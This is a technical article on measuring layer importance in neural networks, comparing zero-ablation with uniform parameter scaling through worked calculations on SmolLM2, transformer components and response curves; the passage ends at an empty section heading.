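# Zero-ablation and uniform scaling as measures of layer importance in neural networks

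## Layer importance and the two interventions

Layer importance measures how much one layer of a trained neural network contributes to the network's performance. Researchers usually estimate it by changing the layer, leaving the rest of the network alone, and measuring how much worse the network performs. Zero-ablation sets all of the layer's parameters to zero, while uniform scaling multiplies them all by the same factor, such as 0.9 or 0.5. Either test gives every layer a score that can be used to rank the layers, but the two tests can produce different rankings.

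### Layers in a small transformer

A neural network computes its output from its input in stages called layers. The numbers that determine what a layer computes are its parameters, and training adjusts them until the network does its task well. In a language model, the input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the output is a probability for every token that could come next. *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models.

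SmolLM2-135M, which Hugging Face released in 2024, is small enough to serve as an example. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) places it in the Llama family, whose design it follows. It has 30 layers and represents each token between layers as a vector of 576 numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, counts seven weight matrices per layer, four for attention and three for feed-forward. The dimensions in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) give about 3.5 million parameters per layer, or 106 million across all 30. Nearly all the rest of the model's 135 million parameters are in the table that turns tokens into vectors. None of the seven matrices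 has a bias, a constant that some networks add to a matrix's output.

A layer of SmolLM2 adds to its input instead of replacing it. If x is the vector that enters and f(x) is what the layer computes from it, then x + f(x) is the vector that leaves. The path that carries x past the computation is the residual connection. It comes from computer vision, where *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) defined the same block, y = F(x) + x, and pointed out that the shortcut needs no parameters of its own. In a transformer the addition happens twice per layer. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the steps for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, and SmolLM2 has the same arrangement:

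- a = Attention(Norm(x))
- m = FeedForward(Norm(x + a))
- output = x + a + m

The layer's whole contribution f(x) is therefore a + m, the difference between what leaves the layer and what entered.

Norm stands for normalization, a step that rescales a vector to a standard size. The most common version in current language models divides each entry by the root mean square of all the entries, then multiplies it by a learned number, the gain. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13) before the gains apply, so their original sizes are lost. SmolLM2 normalizes only the copy of x that goes into the attention or feed-forward computation, so the x on the residual path keeps its size.

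### From performance to a ranking

A language model's performance is usually measured by its loss. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* defines the loss for one token as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines perplexity as the exponential of that average. Wietrzykowski measured a perplexity of 22.60 for the intact SmolLM2-135M, which corresponds to a loss of 3.12 and is equivalent to guessing uniformly among 22.6 tokens. The test text was only ten sentences long, so small differences from that baseline mean little. Accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly, is a coarser measure.

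A layer's importance score is how much an intervention on that layer changes one of these measures. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) use the simplest form, which is the loss with the layer bypassed minus the normal loss. If bypassing a layer raised SmolLM2's loss from 3.12 to 3.50, the layer's score would be 0.38. A negative score means that the network does better without the layer. The ranking keeps only the order of the scores, so a layer ranks one place above the next whether its score is one per cent higher or a hundred times as high.

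On a fixed text, loss and perplexity always rank the layers identically, because perplexity rises whenever the loss rises. Accuracy can rank them differently, and the result can also depend on how the model is tested. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. When they compared the probabilities that the model assigned to candidate answers, most of the damage came from removing the earliest layers. When the model had to generate an answer, removing middle and deep layers also did substantial damage. A fair comparison of zero-ablation and uniform scaling therefore requires using the same measure on the same material for both.

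### One family, indexed by α

Write θ for all the parameters of one layer and L for the network's loss. Uniform scaling replaces θ with αθ and leaves every other layer as it was. The importance score is then

I(α) = L(αθ) − L(θ).

When α = 1, the layer is unchanged and its score is zero. Setting α = 0 makes every parameter of the layer zero, which is zero-ablation. Scaling by 0.9 and zeroing the layer therefore measure the same function of α at two points. Each value of α gives its own ranking of the layers. Because a layer applies several matrices in sequence, scaling its parameters by α generally changes its output by a different factor.

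Wietrzykowski scaled nine layers of SmolLM2 together that an earlier test had marked as redundant. A factor of 0.9 raised the perplexity from 22.60 to 26.95, and a factor of 0 raised it to about 15.5 million. These figures don't rank single layers, because all nine changed at once, but they make it hard to treat mild scaling as a weaker form of removal.

### Four operations that go by the name of ablation

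Researchers use the word ablation loosely, and at least four operations travel under it.

Zeroing the parameters is zero-ablation as defined above. In SmolLM2 this leaves only x, because the last matrix in the attention part is zero, so a = 0, and so is the last matrix in the feed-forward part, so m = 0. Zeroing the output leaves the parameters unchanged and replaces f(x) with zero while the network runs. This also works on pieces smaller than a layer, and *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) applies it to attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention part. Skipping the layer means feeding its input straight to the next layer, as Csordás and colleagues do. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, skip one attention or feed-forward part at a time and keep the connection around it, so that f(x) + x becomes x. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark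 (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, also skip whole layers but call this zero ablation.

Confusing the names does no harm in SmolLM2, since zeroing the parameters, zeroing the output and skipping the layer all turn x + f(x) into x. They are equivalent because the model has no biases and does not normalize after the addition. If a network has biases and the experimenter zeroes only the weight matrices, the layer may still add a constant vector to everything that passes through it. Some transformers normalize after the addition, so that a block computes Norm(x + f(x)). Zeroing the output then leaves Norm(x), whereas skipping the whole block leaves x. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network of this type, zeroes the outputs of later layers but deliberately keeps their normalization steps and gains. Zeroing those gains too would have removed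 the residual path along with the layer.

Zeroing and skipping differ more in a plain chain, where each layer's output is the next layer's input. Zeroing a layer blocks the signal, because the layer then produces the same output for every input and nothing downstream can recover what the input was. Skipping a layer passes the signal on, but to a layer that never received such vectors in training. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) tried skipping on both plain and residual networks, using small images from the CIFAR-10 collection. In a 15-layer plain chain of the VGG type, removing any single layer reduced performance to chance. In a 110-layer residual network, removing most single blocks had no noticeable effect, and only removing the blocks that shrink the image made a modest difference. They attribute the difference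 to the number of routes a signal can take. A plain chain has one route, while a network of n residual blocks has 2ⁿ, because the signal can go through or around each block, and removing one block still leaves half of them.

Deleting a layer and retraining the rest differs from zero-ablation because the other layers change as well. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed layers from a Llama model, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 79.3% to 0.9%. Retraining all the remaining parameters on the same kind of problem brought accuracy back to 51.5% at best. Only the 0.9% is comparable with a zero-ablation score, because it reflects how far the trained network depended on the missing layers. The 51.5% also depends on what the remaining layers could learn to do in their place.

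The table gives the altered layer's output in each case, assuming that zeroing the parameters includes any biases but leaves unchanged any normalization step after the addition.

| Operation | Residual block, x + f(x) | Plain chain, f(x) | Normalization after the addition, Norm(x + f(x)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing the parameters | x | 0 | Norm(x) |
| Zeroing the output | x | 0 | Norm(x) |
| Skipping the layer | x | x | x |
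| Deleting and retraining | x, and the other layers change | x, and the other layers change | x, and the other layers change |

### Who needs a ranking

People who prune models have the most direct need for a ranking of layers by importance, because they have to choose which layers to remove to make a model smaller and faster. Shrestha and colleagues used two common rules: drop the layers whose output points in nearly the same direction as their input, or drop layers from the end of the network backwards. Each rule takes little computation and stands in for ranking layers by how much their removal damages the model.

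Other researchers want to know where in a network an ability is located. For example, in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tested whole layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, each in four versions: the base model and versions further trained on instructions, on another model's answers, or by reinforcement learning. In every version they set all weights and biases of one layer to zero, measured accuracy, and restored the layer before testing the next. On two sets of mathematics problems, zeroing any of a few critical layers, mainly layer 23 in the Qwen models and layers 15 and 18 in the Llama models, cut accuracy by 60 to 80% from the baseline. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the largest drops were only 10 to 30%. The critical layers were largely the same in all four versions, so Nepal and colleagues conclude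 that pre-training, the first, general phase of training, determines which layers are critical.

With layer 23 zeroed, Qwen still wrote fluent step-by-step solutions, but in one example it calculated 120 divided by 0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Zeroing some of the earliest layers made the output incoherent. Nepal and colleagues write the output of a zeroed layer as a normalized copy of its input. That formula fits networks that normalize after the addition, but in Llama 3.1, according to the equations of Csordás and colleagues, the input passes through unchanged. This error in the description does not affect the measured accuracies.

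*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reports that zeroing selected attention heads generally lowers accuracy more than zeroing the same number of random heads, and that the model sometimes keeps producing reasoning-like text without reaching an answer. *Thinking Sparks!* interprets such results more cautiously than most papers. It treats a large drop only as evidence that a head is necessary under complete removal, partly because zero may be an unnatural value for a head's output.

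Abbes and colleagues found that layer rankings can nearly reverse when the method changes. In every transformer they tested with up to 14 billion parameters, the layers whose removal hurt most tended to be the ones that fine-tuning altered least. But those methods measure different quantities, the damage from removing a layer and how much the layer changes during training. Zero-ablation and uniform scaling act on the same parameters and can use the same loss on the same text, so one would expect them to agree.

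The definition of I(α) allows the two interventions to rank layers differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a loss of 3.12, and that multiplying layer A by 0.9 raises it to 3.14, while multiplying layer B by 0.9 raises it to 3.30. Layer B looks nine times as important as layer A. But if zeroing A raises the loss to 9.00 and zeroing B raises it to 4.10, A looks six times as important as B by this measure. Nepal and colleagues ran their experiment only at α = 0, so they showed that Qwen cannot do mathematics without layer 23, but it remains open whether the same layer would rank first at α = 0.9.

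## How scaling the parameters changes a layer's output

Multiplying every parameter of a layer by 0.9 shrinks the layer's output by more than 10%, because the signal passes through several matrices in turn and each scaled matrix shrinks it again. Scaling only the matrices of a SmolLM2 layer by 0.9 reduces the feed-forward output to about 73% of its original size and the attention output to roughly 81%. It also changes how attention weighs the tokens.

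### Feed-forward parts

The older kind of feed-forward part has two matrices. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, gives a version without biases, which amounts to

F(u) = W₂ · max(W₁u, 0),

where u is the normalized vector that enters. The step in the middle, ReLU, turns negative entries into zeros and passes positive ones on unchanged. When W₁ becomes αW₁, every entry of W₁u becomes α times its old value. A positive α flips no signs, so ReLU blocks the same entries as before. The second matrix then multiplies by α again, and the output is α²F(u). With single numbers in place of matrices, say W₁ = 2, W₂ = 3 and u = 1, the output is 6. At α = 0.9 it is 2.7 × 1.8 = 4.86, which is 81% of 6, and at α = 0.5 it is 1.5, which is 25%.

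A function that responds to scaled parameters in this way is homogeneous, and the exponent is its degree. Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, list rules for computing a network's degree from its parts. Applying a weight matrix raises the degree by one, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the degree of a product is the sum of its factors' degrees. The ReLU part therefore has degree 2. The rule for ReLU holds for any activation φ with φ(z) = z·φ′(z). Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, name ReLU, leaky ReLU and the linear function as examples.

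Most current language models use a gated design with three matrices. Shazeer proposed the usual version, SwiGLU, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that have it. SmolLM2's three feed-forward matrices have the same arrangement:

F(u) = W₂ · (SiLU(Wu) ⊗ Vu)

Here ⊗ means entry-by-entry multiplication. SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and each entry of SiLU(Wu) acts as a gate that controls how much of the matching entry of Vu passes through. Scaling the parameters by α multiplies Vu by α and the gate by about α, and the scaled W₂ contributes another factor of α. The output is therefore multiplied by about α³, which is 0.73 at α = 0.9 and 0.125 at α = 0.5.

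SiLU is the only reason this scaling is approximate. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) confirms that V and W₂ trade scale exactly when the gate stays fixed, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the output unchanged. SiLU, however, does not satisfy φ(z) = z·φ′(z), the condition for a function's output to scale in proportion to its input. The two sides never differ by more than 0.44, which is negligible for a large positive z but large compared with SiLU's small outputs for negative z. At α = 0.5, a hidden unit whose gate input is 2 keeps 10% of its contribution instead of 12.5%, while a unit at −2 keeps 28%. At −5 the gate is almost closed, and halving its input opens it enough to raise the unit's contribution to 1.4 times its original value, though from a tiny base. Because the units scale by different factors, the output changes direction as well as size. The factors differ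 less at α = 0.9, where the unit at 2 keeps 71% and the unit at −2 keeps 87%.

Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, derive the same exponent formally. They prove that SwiGLU is "near-homogeneous" of degree 2 in its parameters, and their composition rule gives degree 3 when the output matrix is included. But their definition only requires the error to grow more slowly than the main term as the parameters grow, whereas an importance test shrinks the parameters. The direct calculation is therefore the better guide for α = 0.5.

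### Attention parts

An attention part has four matrices. Two of them, query and key, determine how much a token takes from itself and each earlier token, while the value and output matrices determine what it takes. Each attention head computes a score for every pair of tokens i and j,

S = (W_Q uᵢ) · (W_K uⱼ) / √d,

where d is the length of the two vectors in the product. A function called softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. The head averages the value vectors W_V uⱼ with these weights, and the output matrix W_O maps the average back to the residual path.

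If the attention weights stayed fixed, the output would be exactly α² times the original, because the value and output matrices contribute one factor of α each. But the attention weights change, because the query and key matrices are also scaled by α, which multiplies the scores by α². Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Controlling changes to attention logits*, call this the "quadratic structure" of attention and describe a training method, QK-clip, that relies on it. When the largest score in a head exceeds a threshold, QK-clip multiplies the head's query and key matrices by √γ each, which multiplies the scores by γ. With a threshold of 100 and a largest score of 400, γ is 0.25 and each matrix is halved. Uniform scaling at α = 0.5 also halves the query and key matrices, but it does so in every head in the layer, whether its scores are large or not.

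Smaller scores lie closer together, and softmax turns them into more even weights. Take three tokens with the invented scores 4, 2 and 0:

| α | Scores after scaling | Weight of token A | Weight of token B | Weight of token C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 3.24, 1.62, 0 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) proves that dividing the attention scores by a temperature τ above 1 always raises the entropy of the attention weights, a measure of how evenly they spread, unless all the scores are equal. Scaling the parameters by α is equivalent to setting τ = 1/α², which is 1.23 at α = 0.9 and 4 at α = 0.5. The effect varies a great deal between heads. For example, if a head attends to only two tokens and their scores differ by 20, the higher-scoring token still gets 99% of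 the weight after scaling by α = 0.5 reduces the difference to 5.

Merrill and colleagues scaled in the opposite direction, multiplying the parameters of four pretrained transformers by 1,000, which makes each head attend only to its highest-scoring tokens. In T5 and XLNet, the final vectors still pointed in nearly the original direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. RoBERTa reached only 0.65. Trained attention in some models is evidently close to this extreme already, so sharpening it further changes little. Flattening attention moves it away from this extreme, and the experiment gives no reason to think that is harmless.

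Flattening can offset the shrinkage that the value and output matrices cause. Many heads put most of their attention on a "sink", usually the first token, when they have little to add. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that sink tokens consistently have small value vectors, and *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) puts them at a third to a tenth of the typical size. If token A in the table is a sink with a value vector of length 0.1, B and C have value vectors of length 1, and all three vectors are perpendicular, the head's output has practically the same length at α = 0.9 as before scaling, because attention shifts from the sink to tokens with larger value vectors. At α = 0.5 the output keeps 62% of its length, where α² would give 25%. If A's value vector also has length 1, flattening shortens the output further, because it averages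 the perpendicular vectors more evenly. The output then keeps 76% of its length at α = 0.9 and 18% at α = 0.5. These heads are invented, but they show that α² is only a loose estimate of how much an attention part's output shrinks.

### Biases, gains and normalized queries

With biases, a layer's output no longer scales as a simple power of α. In a ReLU part, the first bias, b₁, shrinks together with W₁u, so the hidden activations still scale by α. The second, b₂, is added after the last matrix, so the output becomes α² times the matrix term plus αb₂. If an output entry of 4 consists of 3 from the matrix term and 1 from the bias, scaling by 0.5 leaves 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, which is 31% of the original instead of 25%. Scaling the matrices but not the biases also changes which units are active. A unit with W₁u = 2 and b₁ = −1.5 outputs 0.5 after ReLU, but at α = 0.5 the sum is −0.5 and the unit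 outputs 0. Merrill and colleagues found similar curves for transformers with and without biases, but they measured only the direction of the output, in untrained networks whose weights they scaled up.

The gains of the normalization steps, which are also parameters of the layer, matter more. In SmolLM2 one set of gains comes before the attention part and another before the feed-forward part. If "all parameters" includes them, u is multiplied by α before any matrix is applied. A ReLU part then has degree 3. In a gated part the smaller u enters both the gate and the value, which raises the exponent from about 3 to about 5. In attention it enters the queries, keys and values, so the scores are multiplied by α⁴ and the output by α³, apart from the effect of flattening. A report of "scaling by 0.5" that doesn't mention the gains leaves open whether a gated part kept 12.5% of its output or 3%.

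Some recent models, including OLMo 3 and Qwen 3, also normalize the queries and keys before computing the attention scores. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, show that this step erases the vectors' sizes almost completely. A trace remains only because of a small constant that prevents division by zero. To test how much the sizes matter, they swapped key sizes between tokens in models with 190 million parameters. The loss rose by 0.188 with standard attention and by 0.00012 with normalized queries and keys.

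In such a model, shrinking the query and key matrices does not change the attention scores, so the attention pattern does not flatten. But the normalization has its own gains, and *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) points out that these still scale the scores. Multiplying both sets of gains by α restores the factor of α². Shrinking a layer's parameters therefore flattens attention in Qwen 3 only if the experimenter includes these gains, which are a few short vectors.

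The next table lists the factors for parts without biases. The factor for the attention output holds for a fixed attention pattern, and the last column also includes the gains that act on u.

| Quantity | Matrices scaled | At α = 0.9 | At α = 0.5 | Gains on u scaled too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU feed-forward output | α² | 0.81 | 0.25 | α³ |
| Gated feed-forward output | about α³ | 0.73 | 0.125 | about α⁵ |
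| Attention output | α² | 0.81 | 0.25 | α³ |
| Attention scores | α² | 0.81 | 0.25 | α⁴ |
| Attention scores, normalized queries and keys | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### One α, several strengths

Scaling by the same α changes the output of some parts more than that of others. At α = 0 this difference disappears, because every part outputs zero regardless of its exponent or attention pattern.

Uniform scaling can give equally important layers different scores even in a standard transformer, where all layers have the same design, because layers differ in how much of their contribution comes from attention and how much from the feed-forward part. Suppose that layer A contributes almost entirely through attention and layer B through a gated feed-forward part, that both contributions matter equally, and that the loss rises in proportion to the share removed. With the attention pattern fixed, A's output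 scales as α² and B's as α³. Setting α = 0.9 therefore removes 19% of A's output and 27% of B's, so B scores 43% higher. At α = 0.5 the shares are 75% and 87.5%, and B scores 17% higher. At α = 0 the two layers tie. The relative difference approaches 50% as α approaches 1, because a tiny reduction in α removes a share of the output proportional to the exponent.

Some disagreement between the two tests thus comes from the tests themselves rather than from the layers' importance. Under these assumptions, exponents of 2 and 3 can reverse the order of two layers only if their scores are within a factor of 1.5 of each other. They cannot explain a case where one layer looks nine times as important as the other at α = 0.9, but the other looks six times as important at α = 0. Flattened attention and reopened gates could widen this range, by amounts that depend on each layer's trained weights.

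Wietrzykowski scaled nine SmolLM2 layers by 0.9, which, given these exponents, may have reduced their output by more than 10%. If the scaling covered only the matrices, it reduced the output of the feed-forward parts by about 27% and that of the attention parts by roughly 19%, not counting any effect of flattening.

### Two ways to fix the strength

One remedy is to scale only the last matrix of each part (W_O in attention and W₂ in the feed-forward part) and any bias that follows it. For the same input, the queries, keys and gates then keep their values, so the part's output is scaled by exactly α. This remedy fails in models that normalize each part's output before adding it to the residual path, a design that *LayerRoPE* (2026) calls Peri-Norm. The normalization undoes the scaling, so the experimenter has to scale the normalization's gains instead.

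The other remedy is to multiply the layer's output by a factor s while the network runs, without changing the parameters, so that x + f(x) becomes x + s·f(x). This works for every design, and the experimenter chooses s directly. For a single attention or feed-forward part without an output normalization, it gives the same result as scaling the last matrix by s.

For a whole transformer layer with input x, the two remedies give slightly different results. Scaling the last matrices of both the attention and feed-forward parts by s shrinks the attention output a, so the feed-forward part receives Norm(x + s·a) and computes a slightly different output. Multiplying the layer's total contribution by s leaves the feed-forward input unchanged and gives x + s·(a + m), where m is the original feed-forward output. Both remedies give x at s = 0, so the choice between them affects the result only when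 the scaling is partial.

A third option is to choose a separate α for each part so that the outputs shrink equally. Reaching s = 0.9 then requires α = 0.95 for a ReLU part and about 0.97 for a gated one. This option still flattens the attention.

### Equal factors remove unequal amounts

Even with the same s everywhere, some layers lose more than others, because the updates they add differ in size relative to the vector on the residual path. That vector tends to grow with depth. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) traces the growth to simple geometry. The squared length after an update is

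‖x + f‖² = ‖x‖² + 2x·f + ‖f‖²,

so the length increases unless f points far enough against x to make the middle term outweigh the last. If x starts with length 1 and every update has length 1 and is perpendicular to it, the length is 2 after three updates and 10 after ninety-nine. An update of the same length is then half as long as the vector it joins in the first case and a tenth as long in the second.

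The next layer normalizes its input, so the direction of the input vector matters more than its length. A perpendicular update of length 1 turns a vector of length 2 by 26.6°, and scaling the update by s = 0.9 reduces that angle by 2.3°. For a vector of length 10, the same scaling reduces the angle by only 0.6°.

Real networks show the same growth at different rates. Over the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) analysed, the length grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. Csordás and colleagues measured the effect of this growth on the layers of Llama 3.1 70B, using ten problems from GSM8K. They divided the length of each layer's contribution, a + m, by the length of the vector that entered the layer. The ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers.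 The drop was steepest in attention. They explain that training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, discourages this.

Scaling by s = 0.9 therefore removes a smaller part of the residual vector in most layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B than in layers in the first half. The Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters gave similar curves. In Qwen3-32B, however, the early layers contributed relatively less than the late ones.

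The direction of the updates changed at about the same depth. After the earliest layers, most updates in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B pointed partly against the residual vector, which suggests that those layers erase earlier content. In the second half, they pointed partly along it. Scaling down an erasing layer leaves more of the earlier content in place, whereas scaling down a reinforcing layer leaves the residual vector shorter and changes its direction less.

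These differences in size affect both tests, unlike the exponents. Setting s = 0 also removes a large piece of the residual vector at one depth and a small piece at another. If the loss rises in proportion to the amount removed, a small update lowers a layer's score equally in both tests and the two rankings agree. Correcting for size by shrinking small updates more would be a mistake, since a layer may be unimportant because it adds little. However, a small update does not prove that a layer is unimportant. When Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half had much less influence on the computations of later layers than skipping an earlier one, but it changed the model's output probabilities about as much.

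## The response curve that joins small scaling to full removal

A response curve plots the network's loss against the factor α applied to one layer. The curves of all layers meet at α = 1, where the network is intact. Scaling by 0.9 gives the loss close to that point, and zero-ablation gives the loss at α = 0. The two tests can rank the layers differently only if some of the curves cross between α = 0 and α = 0.9.

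### A gate on every unit

The comparison is much older than transformers. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky looked for units they could remove from small networks. A unit is one element of a layer and outputs a single number. They multiplied each unit's output by a factor called a gate. The unit works normally when its gate is 1 and has no influence when it is 0. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error with the gate at 0 minus its error with the gate at 1, which is a zero-ablation score. Measuring this takes a full pass through the training examples for every unit, so they estimated it by taking the slope of the error at gate 1 and extending it in a straight line to 0. Backpropagation, which computes slopes during training, gives this estimate for all units at once.

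Their first test network had four inputs, and the correct output always matched input A. The other inputs were only partly correlated with it, or not at all. The figures are averages over 100 training runs:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the output | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Weight to the hidden unit | 3.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Relevance, from closing the gate | 5.36 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
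| Estimate, from the slope at 1 | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

Mozer and Smolensky call the last two profiles qualitatively identical, and A does stand out in both. But the estimate for A is less than a tenth of its true relevance, and the other three inputs come out in the order C, D, B instead of B, C, D. Those three differ by only a few hundredths, so their order may be noise, but the shortfall for A is too large to be noise. A likely cause is the S-shaped function that each unit applies to its input. Training pushes the outputs onto the flat ends of the S. Closing a gate slightly then changes the output little, but closing it fully moves the output off the flat part.

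In the second test, the network had to answer yes if inputs A and B were both on (the rule) or if all four inputs were off (the exception). Training produced one hidden unit for each. The rule unit accounts for 15 of the 16 possible inputs. With a linear error, the distance between output and target, its slope estimate averaged 1.49, against 0.17 for the exception unit. With the squared error, the estimates were 0.029 and 0.033, so the exception unit ranked higher.

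The reversal occurs because the slope of the squared error shrinks as the error does. If an output is a distance e from its target, the squared error changes 2e times as fast as the output, so examples that the network already fits closely contribute little to the change in loss. The network learns the exception last, so its remaining error is larger and dominates the sum. A language model's loss behaves similarly. Its slope with respect to the correct token's raw score, before the softmax, is p − 1, where p is the probability of that token. For the same change in raw score, a token predicted with p = 0.99 therefore contributes a fiftieth as much as one predicted with p = 0.5. Mild scaling mostly measures the effect on tokens predicted with less confidence, whereas removing a layer can ruin the confident predictions as well.

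The slope was still good enough for pruning. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network to classify toy trains as eastbound or westbound using seven features, though certain pairs are enough on their own. They repeatedly removed the input with the lowest estimated importance and retrained the network, which gave it a chance to recover from each removal. All 100 runs ended with a sufficient pair, whereas random removal would do so 9.5% of the time.

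### The slope at one end and the average slope

The same two quantities exist for a whole layer. With L(α) short for L(αθ), the importance score is I(α) = L(α) − L(1). Raising α by a tiny amount dα changes each parameter θᵢ by θᵢ dα. The loss then changes by that amount times its slope with respect to the parameter. Adding up over all the layer's parameters gives

L′(α) = θ · ∇L(αθ),

where ∇L, the gradient, is the list of those slopes, taken at the scaled parameters. The local sensitivity is the value at α = 1, the inner product of the layer's weights and their gradient. For a factor close to 1,

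I(α) ≈ −(1 − α) L′(1),

so a layer with a slope of −0.5 scores about 0.05 at α = 0.9.

Removing the layer adds up the slopes along the whole way:

I(0) = L(0) − L(1) = −∫₀¹ L′(α) dα.

The interval has length 1, so this integral is also an average. Zero-ablation therefore measures the negative of the response curve's average slope, while very mild scaling measures the slope at one end.

Tanaka and colleagues call the product of a parameter and its gradient "synaptic saliency" and equate it, up to sign, with the score in *Skeletonization*. The two are related because multiplying a unit's output by a gate is equivalent to scaling all its outgoing weights. The slope for the gate is therefore the sum of the products over those weights, and the slope for a layer is the sum over all its parameters. In some networks the layer sums are all equal, so the slope cannot rank the layers.

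Abbes and colleagues describe a gradient score as a tangent and an ablation score as a finite jump, and conclude that "disagreement is the generic case and agreement is the exception". This is true of the exact values, but rankings can agree even when the values differ. In the transformers they tested, gradient-based rankings agreed better with ablation than with the changes made by fine-tuning. Their gradient score is the length of the gradient, which is different from L′(1). If the gradient is long but perpendicular to the layer's weights, the score is high even though scaling the layer slightly has no first-order effect.

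### When the curves cross

The two tests must agree on the ranking of layers if all the response curves have the same shape and differ only in height. Layer k then has the curve Iₖ(α) = cₖ g(α), with the same function g for every layer, and wherever g is positive the ranking is the order of the cₖ. The tests can also agree when the shapes differ, as long as the same curve in each pair of layers is higher at both of the factors tested.

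All the curves start from zero at α = 1, so just to the left of that point the layer with the steepest downward slope ranks first. A different order at α = 0 requires a crossing on the way. Take two layers with these invented curves:

| α | Layer A: 1 − α | Layer B: 3(1 − α)⁴ | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0003 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 | A |
| 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.68 | nearly equal |
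| 0 | 1 | 3 | B |

Layer A looks more than 300 times as important as layer B at α = 0.9, but B looks three times as important as A at α = 0. The curves cross where 3(1 − α)³ = 1, at α ≈ 0.31, so even halving the parameters would wrongly predict that removing A does more damage. The slope of A is −1 everywhere. The slope of B is 0 at α = 1 and −12 at α = 0, and averages −3, as the integral requires.

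The network still works when layer B is weakened, but not when it is removed. In *SInGE*, Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022) found neurons that behave like this in ResNet-56, a residual network trained on CIFAR-10. They shrank a neuron's weights step by step towards zero and recorded the length of the gradient at each step. For some of the randomly chosen neurons they plotted, this length started low and rose considerably as the weights shrank. A score taken with the weights at full strength would mark such neurons as safe to remove.

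Their remedy was to multiply weight length by gradient length at every step and add up the results. They then removed neurons in order of this score, without retraining, and compared the accuracy with that of the same product taken only at full strength. The intact network scored 93.5%:

| Parameters removed | Score at full strength only | Score summed along the way |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 92.4% | 93.2% |
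| 85% | 90.3% | 92.8% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 85.4% |

With ten classes, chance is 10%. The local score did almost as well until the choice became difficult, and then it failed completely. The summed score is not quite the same as the zero-ablation effect, because the length of a gradient is never negative. If the output changes as the scale falls and then changes back, both movements raise the score, although they cancel at full removal.

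Other components have nearly straight curves. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) shrinks the residual vector of one token at one layer by a fraction ε and measures the drop in the log-probability of the answer. The measurements use Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on eight worked solutions to GSM8K problems and cover only the positions where the intervention had the largest effects. The median drop stayed within about 10% of the straight-line prediction, but a median can be straight even if individual curves bend in both directions. The intervention also changes only one token's vector, while scaling a layer's parameters changes that layer's contribution to every token.

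Wietrzykowski's experiment scaling nine SmolLM2 layers together gives a rough indication of the curve's shape for larger changes. The resulting perplexities correspond to a rise in loss of about 0.18 at α = 0.9 and 13.4 at α = 0. The rise at α = 0.9 is therefore about 1.3% of the rise at full removal, compared with the 10% that a linear response would give.

### The slope at the end of training

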